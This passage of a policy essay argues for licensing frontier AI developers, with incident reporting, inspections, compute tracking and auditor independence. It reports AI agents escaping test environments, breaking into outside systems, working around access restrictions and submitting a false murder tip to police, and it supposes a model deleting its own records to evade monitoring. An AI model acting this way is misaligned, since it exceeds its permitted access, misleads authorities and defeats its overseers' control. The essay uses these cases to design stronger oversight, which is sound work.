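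Fresh permission before internal deployment matters most for models that may never be released, such as Anthropic's Model 2, which Axios reported the company had no plans to release. The application could follow the outline of Anthropic's August risk report, which has sections on the review before internal use, weight security, isolation during training, monitoring and the limits of its evidence. The authority would also require the test records and the licensee's proposed permissions for the model.

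A developer could avoid this condition by describing months of useful work as testing, so the licence should treat the model as deployed once staff rely on its output for anything other than evaluating it. The licence also should not treat a missed deadline as permission. OpenAI's proposed framework would do so, and it would not let the government's evaluator block a release.

Permission also needs renewal, because staff will give the model new tools and new work. METR designed its assessment to examine whole companies periodically, whether or not they were about to release anything. A licence could adopt that schedule, but it should not copy the terms METR had to accept. The four companies could withdraw without public notice before approving any confidential information, and METR sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions.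 An assessor with a legal right to the evidence would depend less on the companies' goodwill.

### Incident reports

An incident report would identify the model and list the outside machines it reached, with their countries where known. It would state whether the model's weights had left the company and whether any copy might still be running. The countries matter for the duty of prevention because another government cannot search for copies on its territory unless someone warns it.

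*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* notes that no federal agency had advance visibility into the July escape. A reporting rule would have helped only if OpenAI's staff had recognized the early signs as reportable, and vague definitions make that harder. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents, officials had still not settled which incidents count. The draft condition avoids the word "critical" and relies on events that engineers can identify, such as a connection outside the approved list or a job without a named owner. It will produce many trivial reports, and the authority will need software to sort them.

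Incidents that nobody notices are a harder problem. One of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. If the 72 hours begin when staff discover a breach, a developer can avoid having to report a breach by not searching its records. The licence should therefore also require developers to search all agent records at least once a month and give officials a sample to check by hand, since the model that reviews the transcripts may share the faults of the model that wrote them.

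## Enforcing a licence with the vigilance the duty demands

A developer that breaks its licence conditions is unlikely to report it, so the authority needs inspectors. The duty of prevention also requires inspections, because it demands vigilance. If another state accuses a government of neglect, that government will need records showing that it carried them out.

### What officials must do and record

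| Task | What officials do | Records that would show they did it |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Compare the list of licences with chip sales, data-centre reports and electricity use | The register of large chip owners, with a note of how officials resolved each mismatch |
| Inspect | Visit without warning and compare the real network and permissions with those the developer filed | Dated notes of the faults they found and of when the developer fixed them |
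| Test | Repeat some of the developer's escape trials | Full transcripts, including trials that went badly for the developer |
| Receive incident reports | Log each report, rank it and warn the countries affected | The times of the event, its discovery, the report and each warning |
| Suspend | Order a halt and check that the chips have stopped | The order, its reasons, and job records from after it took effect |
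| Revoke | End the permission and secure the weights | A reasoned decision, and a list of everyone who still holds the weights |
| Punish | Fine or prosecute | The calculation behind the fine and proof of payment |

A judge would more readily believe an inspection file full of complaints and overdue repairs than one that records no faults. If an office has inspected a developer forty times and never found a fault, either the developer is exceptionally careful or the inspectors are poor.

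A state that complains of harm normally has to prove its case. In the Corfu Channel case, however, the International Court of Justice recognized that a victim state often cannot collect evidence inside another state's territory, and let it rely more freely on inference. A government that keeps no inspection records therefore risks judges inferring that it never inspected.

Many of these records would contain trade secrets or explain how to attack the developer. Under the July FRONTIER bill, a large developer would publish a redacted version of its yearly audit, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. Another government might reasonably want to see more, and the authority could let that government's experts read the full file in confidence. This would be easier to arrange before an accident than after one.

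Officials can check fairly easily that a company has suspended a model customers use, because the customers lose access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that in practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. Outsiders cannot see whether a company has halted training, so officials would need the job records from the chips to check.

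Revoking a licence is even harder. A pulp mill stands idle without a permit, but a developer that loses its licence still has the model's weights, which are files anyone with access can copy. Officials could seal the machines and record a digital fingerprint of each file, but they couldn't prove that no other copy exists, so inspections would have to continue after the licence ended.

Fines must be large enough to deter violations. The general maximum in the July FRONTIER bill is $1 million a day for each violation, about a fifth of the daily cost of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example. A company might sensibly pay a single fine of that size rather than pause a training run.

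### Finding unlicensed training

On the chips in that example, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 × 10^6

A developer with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to finish such a run, and one with 10,000 would need more than nine months. If everyone who owned more than 1,000 such chips had to report them, officials would know about every site where a developer could finish the run in a useful time.

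Chip owners would report how many chips they have and where. Data centres would report how many chip-days each large customer used. Inspectors would check both against manufacturers' sales records. If a company had bought 20,000 chips and declared 12,000, an inspector would ask about the other 8,000. Electricity bills would be another check, because 100,000 chips and their cooling need well over 100 megawatts.

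A developer could avoid the reporting limit by splitting a training run across several data centres. Twenty data centres with 900 chips each would all fall below the limit, but together they could finish the run in about 160 days, or somewhat longer because distant machines exchange data slowly. Officials could catch this by adding up each customer's use across all data centres, whatever their size. This works only if the data centres check who their customers are, because the developer could otherwise rent from each one through a different shell company.

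It is also difficult to tell what the chips are being used for. Pre-training keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, a pattern a data centre's operator can recognize. In much of later training, the model attempts tasks, which looks similar to serving customers. A company could describe such a run as ordinary business, and officials would have to examine the computing jobs to find out whether it was training.

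A developer may also have its offices in one country and rent chips in another. Both states arguably owe the duty of prevention, the home state because it has jurisdiction over the company and the host state because the training takes place on its territory. The host state can inspect the data centre and the home state can question the engineers, but neither will learn much unless they share what they find.

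Employees may be the best source of information, because a large run needs many people and some of them will disapprove of breaking the law. Bullock criticizes the longer draft from which FRONTIER came for protecting only employees who report a violation of federal law. Under a licensing law, this protection would cover someone who reported a secret training run, but not someone who reported that a properly licensed run had become dangerous.

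To decide whether a state had exercised due diligence, a court would ask whether the licensing authority had collected the obvious information and followed up the mismatches. Due diligence does not require the state to find every hidden training run.

### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained none. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions forbade logging in, buying anything or doing anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

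Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of their browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

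Anthropic judged the effects minimal, which seems right. The false tip went to spam, which nobody at the company had arranged, so no detective received it.

An Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A 72-hour reporting deadline that started at discovery would have shortened the 81-day delay by six days.

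The draft licence's monthly search of agent records would have made a much larger difference. If the company had found the tip by 18 August and reported it three days later, the police would have waited 34 days. That assumes the search would have flagged the tip as a problem. Anthropic's wide search of its transcripts, reported on 9 September, found nothing else as serious as its four break-ins. Either that search did not include the tip or the reviewers thought it less important. An authority would therefore need to specify what developers must look for, such as any form that a model submits to a real website.

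Reporting rules might also have missed the tip because it was probably not a "critical safety incident" under the July FRONTIER bill. The company had not lost control of the model in any dramatic sense. The draft licence would have forbidden the test itself, since random webpages cannot be on an approved list of connections. But that licence applies to a new frontier model, and Haiku 4.5 was a small model that Anthropic had released the year before. To catch such cases, the limits on network access and the duty to report would have to cover all of a licensed developer's agents.

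The report does not name the organizations affected, partly at their own request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable in a public document, but a regulator would need the names in confidence to tell whether any of the organizations were abroad and, if so, to warn their governments.

Anthropic's response shows how quickly a developer can act once it knows of a problem. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Officials with the power to suspend could have ordered this on 30 July, when the company disclosed its first three break-ins. The false tip had already been sent, but the order would have protected other websites for the next ten weeks.

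Outside scrutiny also helped reveal an earlier break-in, in January. Anthropic came across the transcripts while collecting material for METR, which suggests that preparing records for an outsider can expose what an internal search has missed. Claude did not try to hide any of the four break-ins. But a model that deleted its own records would defeat a monthly search, so developers should keep the records on machines that their agents cannot alter.

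### How the Boeing 737 MAX got its certificate

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. It amended an existing certificate because the plane was the twelfth version of a much older design, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The new version had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

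The Transportation Department's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance also did not adequately cover adding new technology to an existing aircraft model. An AI regulator could easily repeat this weakness when a developer updates a model the regulator has already approved.

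The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, as American law allows. World of Aviation reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had only 47 employees. The House Transportation Committee found that this arrangement created conflicts of interest and that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The committee's final report also blamed Boeing's engineers and managers, but called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" (House Transportation Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

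The FAA was also slow to suspend the planes' permission to fly. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA warned pilots but let the planes keep flying. It grounded them only after the second crash, and after China, the European Union and others had already done so.

Both crashes happened abroad, where airlines and governments had relied on an American certificate. No court has held that the United States breached the duty of prevention, and aviation has its own treaties. Still, the case shows how a licence can harm other states when nobody has checked the work behind it, because foreign regulators may rely on the licence and check less carefully themselves.

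The problem persisted despite public attention. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, acting on reports from whistleblowers, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests while the 737 MAX was being recertified. They also thought that senior FAA officials might have obstructed the inspector general's review.

Other industries have had similar failures. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japanese nuclear regulation before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. But it also credits the strict documentation and outside checks required for aviation software, and flying is very safe. Certification can work, but a court deciding whether it had worked in a particular case would need evidence that officials had understood the danger, such as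 their own test results or their reasons for overruling an expert.

### Government testers and private ones

AI regulators will also be tempted to delegate, because few officials know how to test a frontier model. Independent verification organizations can pay more than most governments and hire researchers who would never join the civil service. Government testers have an advantage in testing for weapons and hacking, where the most useful information is often secret. Both groups can make basic mistakes, as the accidents in tests by Anthropic's outside partner and by the UK's AI Security Institute showed.

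An assessor's access depends mostly on the law. The July FRONTIER bill would let private assessors see a very large developer's unredacted records at any time, which is far better than the terms METR had to negotiate. If a developer refuses, government staff can get a warrant or call the police more easily than private assessors can.

Testing is cheap compared with training. The longer draft behind FRONTIER would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's testing centre. That is less than the $170 million cost of the training run in the earlier example, so a licence fee could cover it. Private assessment would save taxpayers money because the developer pays for it, but the main difficulty with private assessment also comes from the developer paying.

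Bullock warns that auditors paid by AI companies will compete to cause their clients the least trouble. An experiment in Gujarat, India, supports this worry and suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories they audited polluted less.

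Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors. With about five frontier developers, there may be only three or four capable assessors, so assigning them at random would achieve less. The authority could still choose the assessor, set the fee and repeat some of the tests. The July FRONTIER bill instead lets the developer hire the assessor, and relies on licensing rules for assessors and a yearly report to Congress on their independence.

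Bullock also complains that under the earlier draft a developer could hire an auditor, hand over its records and then perhaps ignore the advice. The July bill requires an assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Many serious faults fall below that threshold, and a licence could require the developer to fix them by a set date or stop.

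A sensible division would have private organizations do most of the testing, while government staff make the decisions, carry out surprise inspections and repeat a sample of the tests. A state that delegates more than this still keeps its international duty, and other states will hold it responsible if it relies on a careless assessor.

### Whether large firms would capture the regulator

Critics of licensing expect the largest developers to end up controlling the office that licenses them. These companies know the most about the technology, are the obvious next employers of the office's inspectors, and can afford the lawyers. Over time the rules might come to require whatever those companies already do, and a newcomer with a safer but unfamiliar method would fail to meet them. Boeing's influence over the FAA is a reason to take this fear seriously.

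The evidence that licensing concentrates markets is more mixed. American regulators approved more than a hundred new banks in a typical year before the 2008 financial crisis, but only a handful in the years after 2010, when supervision was much stricter. However, economists at the Federal Reserve attributed most of the fall to low interest rates and a weak economy, which made new banks unprofitable. Boeing and Airbus dominate the market for large airliners, but developing one costs so many billions that few companies would try even without certification. Frontier AI was also concentrated before anyone needed a licence, with only about five developers.

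Abolishing the licence would not remove the companies' influence either, because under voluntary commitments developers decide what to promise. ARI's coalition thinks companies cannot be trusted to write their own standards, so it asks Congress to let the government set them. A captured regulator may be little better than voluntary commitments, but journalists, courts and the next government can at least try to reform it.

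Some safeguards would help. The body that promotes the AI industry should not license it, and the nuclear safety convention already requires this separation for nuclear power. The licensing authority could publish how long each applicant waited, so that newcomers could show if they waited longer than established companies. The July FRONTIER bill would let state attorneys general enforce several of its duties, and fifty of them would be harder for a company to capture than one federal office.

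None of this solves the staffing problem. Most inspectors who understand frontier models will come from the companies and may want to go back. A two-year ban on returning would reduce the conflict of interest but also put off some of the best candidates. The authority could partly compensate with higher pay.

### Three states compared

Three hypothetical countries each host one frontier developer. Ardania relies on the developer's promises. Belmora requires no licence, but it registers the developer, chooses its auditors, requires incident reports within 72 hours and can order it to stop. Corvia has copied the whole draft licence into law but employs three clerks and no inspectors.

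In each country, an agent leaves the test environment on day 1 and some of the developer's staff notice on day 14. If nobody intervenes, an agent shuts down a hospital in a neighbouring country on day 60.

| State | Rules | Vigilance | What probably happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardania | None that bind the developer | None, beyond reading what the company sends | Officials learn of the problem from the hospital |
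| Belmora | Adequate, though training can start without permission | Good, if the auditors are competent | A report arrives by day 17, or an audit finds the problem later, and officials stop the tests |
| Corvia | The strictest of the three | Almost none | The developer files no report, and no official notices |

Ardania fails on both counts. Its promises resemble the agreement that AI leaders signed at the White House in September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to ABC News. If the developer decides the escape is too minor to mention, it has broken no law and Ardania has nothing to enforce.

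Belmora might still fail to protect the hospital. The staff might keep quiet and the auditors might look in the wrong place. But Belmora could show a court its audit reports, the orders it had issued and the faults it had made the developer fix. Since due diligence is a duty of effort, that might well be enough to meet it.

Corvia's clerks approved the training run because the form was complete. The developer sent its weekly test results for a month and then stopped, and nobody asked why. Belmora's law was weaker than Corvia's but achieved more because Belmora enforced it.

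The licence may even have made Corvia more dangerous. Its neighbours saw a strict law and did not press for information. The hospital's insurers may have assumed that an official had checked the model. The developer's engineers could tell themselves the same, as people at Boeing could when the FAA signed the certificate.

Corvia also could not plead ignorance of the risk, because its own statute describes that risk and the developer's application contains a forecast of how well the model would replicate. The neighbour could show that Corvia had not enforced its own rules by comparing the licence conditions with the empty inspection file.

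If Corvia's clerks had left the application unread, the developer would have had to wait, and the hospital would have been safe from that model. A licence without inspectors can therefore protect other states as long as the office is willing to refuse or delay applications. Three clerks would probably be unwilling to do that to the country's most valuable company with $4.8 million a day at stake. But unlike Belmora, Corvia can already withhold permission before training, so it could become the most careful of the three states by hiring inspectors, without passing another law.
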